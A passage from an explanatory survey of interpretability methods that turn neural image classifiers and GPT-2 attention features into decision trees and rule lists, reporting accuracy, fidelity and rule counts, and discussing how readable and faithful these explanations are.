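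At each branching point, the tree gives every branch a probability. If it followed only the likelier branch, it could never recover from an early mistake, so Wan and colleagues multiply the probabilities along every path and choose the class with the largest product. Suppose "animal" gets 55% and "vehicle" 45%, with animals split evenly between cats and dogs, and cars getting 90% of the vehicle share. Cats and dogs then get 27.5% each and cars 40.5%, so the label is "car", even though "animal" was the likelier group. The path "vehicle, car" doesn't explain this unless the reader also sees the probabilities for cats and dogs, and with 1,000 classes the label depends on 1,000 products.

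Wan and colleagues also train the network to give the correct path a high probability. The table shows accuracy for one network design, ResNet18, on three collections of photographs.

| Classes | Ordinary network | Tree without the extra training | Tree with the extra training | Tree with WordNet's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| 100 | 75.9% | 61.9% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
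| 200 | 64.1% | 45.5% | 64.2% | 60.3% |

Without the extra training, the tree loses less than one point of accuracy with ten classes but 19 points with 200. The extra training removes almost all of this loss by teaching the networks, which had previously learned to separate only individual classes, to separate groups of classes too. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a tree built on a different network was 76.6% accurate, compared with 77.2% for that network itself. However, a tree with the extra training describes the retrained network, not the original.

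The groups can also be hard to name. Wan and colleagues name each group after the most specific WordNet category that contains all its classes. But the network may group classes by their surroundings, such as fish with boats, and WordNet has no good name for that group. Using WordNet's own groups solves the naming problem, but it reduces accuracy more as classes are added, by 0.6 points with ten classes, 1.8 with 100 and 3.9 with 200.

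Wan and colleagues tested the explanations on people, using networks with ten classes. In one survey, participants saw three images and had to pick the one the network had misclassified. They were right in 237 of 600 responses with the tree's explanations and in only 87 with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected the label. Guessing would be right about 200 times, so the tree helped only a little. Participants did not see the final decision on each path, where about 37% of the tree's errors occur.

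In another survey, participants classified very blurred images after seeing the answers of both the tree and an ordinary network. Both models were right on only 30% of the images, but participants agreed with the tree in 52% of responses and with the network in 28%. Wan and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the tree, but it could equally mean that a readable path makes wrong answers more convincing.

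*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) also checks both the final label and the path to it through a WordNet hierarchy, which has 14 levels and up to 25 branches at a node. With only a few training images per ImageNet class, its method recovered the correct path better than other interpretable methods and was more accurate.

### Asking the questions in words

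A decision labeled "animal or vehicle" is still a comparison of weighted sums inside the network. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues, 2025) tested trees of questions that a person could answer by looking at the picture, such as "What's the sign's primary shape?" A language model drafted each tree and a person corrected it. GPT-4o and two other models that accept images then answered the questions one at a time.

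The tree for ten kinds of object has 19 nodes and a depth of 5. The tree for the 43 traffic signs has 65 nodes. If each sign has one endpoint, the other 22 nodes are questions. That number is low because some questions have more than two answers. But the tree is up to 16 levels deep, because some branches test for one sign after another.

The models were consistently less accurate with the trees than when they chose directly from the list of classes. One reason is that a single wrong answer can send the image down the wrong branch. If each answer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that every answer on a path is right is 86% for three questions and only 44% for 16.

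When Elmansoury and colleagues told GPT-4o the correct sign, it answered 98.2% of the questions on that sign's path correctly, so it seemed to have learned what the signs look like. It probably had more trouble applying the questions to real photographs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. An accurate tree of this kind would be a readable classifier, but it wouldn't show how the model chooses a class when asked directly.

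### Conditions that combine several features

Letting each split test more than one feature can also shorten a tree. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, replace the last layers of a convolutional network with a tree whose splits test weighted sums of the network's features. A split might test whether 0.6a − 0.8b is at least zero, where a and b are two features. Each feature is one number from a filter's grid, so it represents a pattern at a particular place in the picture.

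The training method starts with a tree of fixed shape and random weights, then improves one group of nodes at a time while keeping the others fixed. For each training image that reaches a split, it checks which branch leads to the better label and adjusts the weights to send the image that way. A penalty pushes most weights to zero and removes splits that no longer have any effect.

In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán later applied the approach to Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. The table combines both papers' results.

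| Images | Classes | Network's error | Tree's error | Splits | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 16 | 6.8% | 7.9% | 19 | 20 |
| ImageNet photographs, sparser tree | 16 | 6.8% | 9.6% | 15 | 16 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 13 | 14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | about 11% | 11.7% | 11 | 12 |

For the 16 ImageNet classes, an ordinary tree that tests one feature at a time has 1,381 nodes and an error of 21.2%. The larger of the two trees in the table has 39 nodes and makes fewer than half as many errors. The sparser tree has only one leaf per class, the minimum possible, but makes about 40% more errors than the network.

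Counting splits makes these trees look simpler than they are. Each split in the Fashion-MNIST tree uses between 32 and 219 weights, and the whole tree has about 1,300. A reader can see which way each feature pushes the decision, but no single feature determines it, because a strong response from one can make up for weak responses from others. This makes a weighted sum much harder to read than a condition like "a bed is visible". Hada and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a systematic way to tell what the individual features represent.

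The sparser ImageNet tree uses 408 of the 8,192 available features, or at least 27 per split on average. A tree for 1,000 classes would need at least 999 splits, and at the same rate it would have about 27,000 weights. Neither paper tested more than 16 classes, so the real number could be quite different.

The trees reveal more than the weights alone. For example, the sparser ImageNet tree groups classes partly by their surroundings. Container ships and speedboats share a branch with killer whales, bald eagles and coral reefs, while goldfish, which mostly appear in bowls, are on their own. This suggests the network might misclassify an eagle standing on a road.

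Hada and colleagues also tested whether the tree describes the network faithfully. They used the 39-node tree to find the features that could divert an image from the path to a chosen class, then switched those features off in the original network and slightly increased some that favoured the class. For each of the 16 classes, this made the network give nearly every image the chosen label. The features that matter in the tree therefore also matter in the network, which a high fidelity score could not show.

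### Grouping similar filters

NeSyFOLD-G, introduced in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2023), keeps simple true-or-false conditions but bases each one on a group of filters. It takes the ten images that most activate a filter and compares that filter's grid of responses with the grids of all the others. Filters that respond in similar places join its group. NeSyFOLD-G then averages the strengths of the filters in the group and applies a threshold to the average. The rule learner works as in NeSyFOLD.

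The figures below are averages over five runs with each method.

| Problem | NeSyFOLD fidelity | NeSyFOLD-G fidelity | NeSyFOLD size | NeSyFOLD-G size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 0.93 | 0.93 | 28 | 11 |
| 3 rooms | 0.85 | 0.87 | 49 | 31 |
| 5 rooms | 0.67 | 0.68 | 131 | 83 |
| 10 rooms | 0.23 | 0.33 | 78 | 184 |
| 10 digits | 0.91 | 0.90 | 271 | 216 |
| 43 signs | 0.75 | 0.76 | 418 | 320 |

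Grouping shortened the lists by 61% for two rooms, but only by 20% for the digits and 23% for the signs. For ten rooms, it more than doubled the average size. Padalkar and Gupta explain that the rule learner found no rules in two of the five NeSyFOLD runs and one of the five NeSyFOLD-G runs. The reported spreads suggest that they counted these runs as zeros. If so, the successful runs averaged about 130 conditions and 0.38 fidelity without grouping, and about 230 conditions and 0.41 fidelity with it. The failed runs therefore don't fully explain the increase in size.

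These runs with ten types of room used all 40,000 training photographs, which may be why their fidelity was lower than the 0.46 that NeSyFOLD reached with the selected tenth of the photographs.

A shorter list of grouped conditions may still take as much work to check. If "bed1" stands for four filters, the reader has to look at all four to understand it. Their average response can also exceed the threshold when only some of them respond strongly. Class-specific training shortened the lists for the signs much more, to 99 conditions, and kept one filter per condition.

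### One class, one pair or one decision

Someone who cares only about stop signs can read the rules that separate them from everything else. These rules stay short unless new classes resemble stop signs, but they don't reveal conflicts with the rules for other classes. A photograph of a prison cell, for example, may satisfy both a bathroom rule that requires a toilet and a bedroom rule that requires a bed.

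Fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the network, also becomes easier to misread. With 1,000 equally common classes, a rule that never outputs "stop sign" agrees with the network on 99.9% of yes-or-no answers about stop signs. A useful test must also report how many of the inputs the network labels "stop sign" get the same label from the rules, and how many of the rules' "stop sign" labels match the network's.

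A narrower explanation compares each class only with its most likely rival. For 1,000 classes, this takes at most 1,000 comparisons, rather than the 499,500 needed to cover every pair. In the Fashion-MNIST tree, the split between coats and shirts uses 193 weights, while a split between sneakers and bags uses 32. Similar classes therefore seem to need longer explanations, even in a comparison of just two.

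The sneaker split also shows how easily a reader could overgeneralize from such an explanation. Only 359 of the training images that reach it are bags, about 6% of all bags, because earlier splits send most bags elsewhere. The 32 weights therefore separate sneakers from a few unusual bags, not from bags in general.

Even so, this split helped explain one of the network's mistakes. The split's features are concentrated where a bag has its top-left corner and a shoe usually has a gap. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán found a picture of a bag without that corner, which the network had labelled a shoe. When they drew the corner in, both the network and the tree labelled it a bag.

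The narrowest explanation covers a single decision. LIME, a widely used method, alters copies of one input, records how the network's answers change, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Sawant and Krejčí call such explanations strictly local because the sum is meant to hold only near that input. A path through a decision tree or the chain of rules behind one label is also short, but it comes from a model that covers every input, so the reader can check how the same rule treats other cases.

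An auditor who reads explanations of single decisions can miss a fault that affects only one class. Suppose a network with 1,000 equally common classes recognises one of them by a watermark. If the auditor reads explanations for 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, there is a 37% chance that none will be from that class. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 3,000 explanations. This number grows in proportion to the number of classes, even though each explanation stays short. Choosing a few inputs from every class would be more efficient, but it would still take thousands of explanations.

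### Rules for parts of a language model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, or about 50,000 for GPT-2 small. A rule list that could output every GPT-2 small token would need about 50,000 conditions even if each token had its own predicate, and the number of possible contexts is far larger.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extract rules for GPT-2 small's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses the head's output as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Each set of rules describes when one feature is active, so it has only two outcomes, active or inactive, however large the model's vocabulary is.

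The paper describes three kinds of rule:

- A **skip-gram rule** requires one thing earlier in the text and another at the current token. For example, a feature becomes active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier.
- An **absence rule** describes something that suppresses a feature. A Canadian city followed by "speaks" may favour "English", but Montreal may suppress it.
- A **counting rule** depends on which of two patterns is more frequent.

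The rules come from the head's weights. An earlier token can make a feature more or less active only if the head attends to that token. Friedman and colleagues take the 100 earlier-token features that raise the chosen feature most. For each of these, they take the 100 current-token features that direct the most attention to it. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs and keep the most important ones as skip-gram rules. If any of the kept pairs occurs in the text, the rules predict that the feature is active.

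One study tested 100 features from each attention head and reports that most features can each be described well by about 100 skip-gram rules. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules matched them less closely. At 100 rules per feature, the tested features from all 144 heads would need about 1.4 million rules, and those features are only a sample.

The test was also easier than predicting a feature in ordinary text. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues used the 100 passages that activated it most and 100 in which it was inactive, and kept half of them for evaluation. This selection mostly left out weak activations, which are probably harder to predict. The even split also understates the share of positive predictions that would be wrong when a feature is rare. For example, if rules detect 90% of active cases and wrongly flag 5% of inactive ones, about 95% of their positive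 predictions are correct in an even split, but only about 15% would be correct in ordinary text if the feature is active in 1% of it.

Skip-gram rules also leave out suppression. Friedman and colleagues found that most of the features they examined have at least one distractor, something earlier in the text that attracts more attention and makes the feature less active. Adding absence rules would make the descriptions more complete but longer.

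In the first layer, a rule can be written in terms of actual words, because each input stands for a token. In later layers, the conditions refer to features from earlier layers, which need explanations of their own. The rules also don't show how an active feature changes the next token, so further explanation is needed before a reader can understand why the model produced a word.

Some language-model behaviour has a much shorter description. Sawant and Krejčí describe induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and favour the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, an induction head favours "Sally". Writing a separate rule for every pair of tokens would require about 2.5 billion rules. A single rule with placeholders can replace them: if the current token is A, and B followed A earlier, favour B. This rule stays the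 same length for any vocabulary because it copies its answer from the text instead of naming each possible output. But it describes only this mechanism, and other parts of the model may favour a different token.
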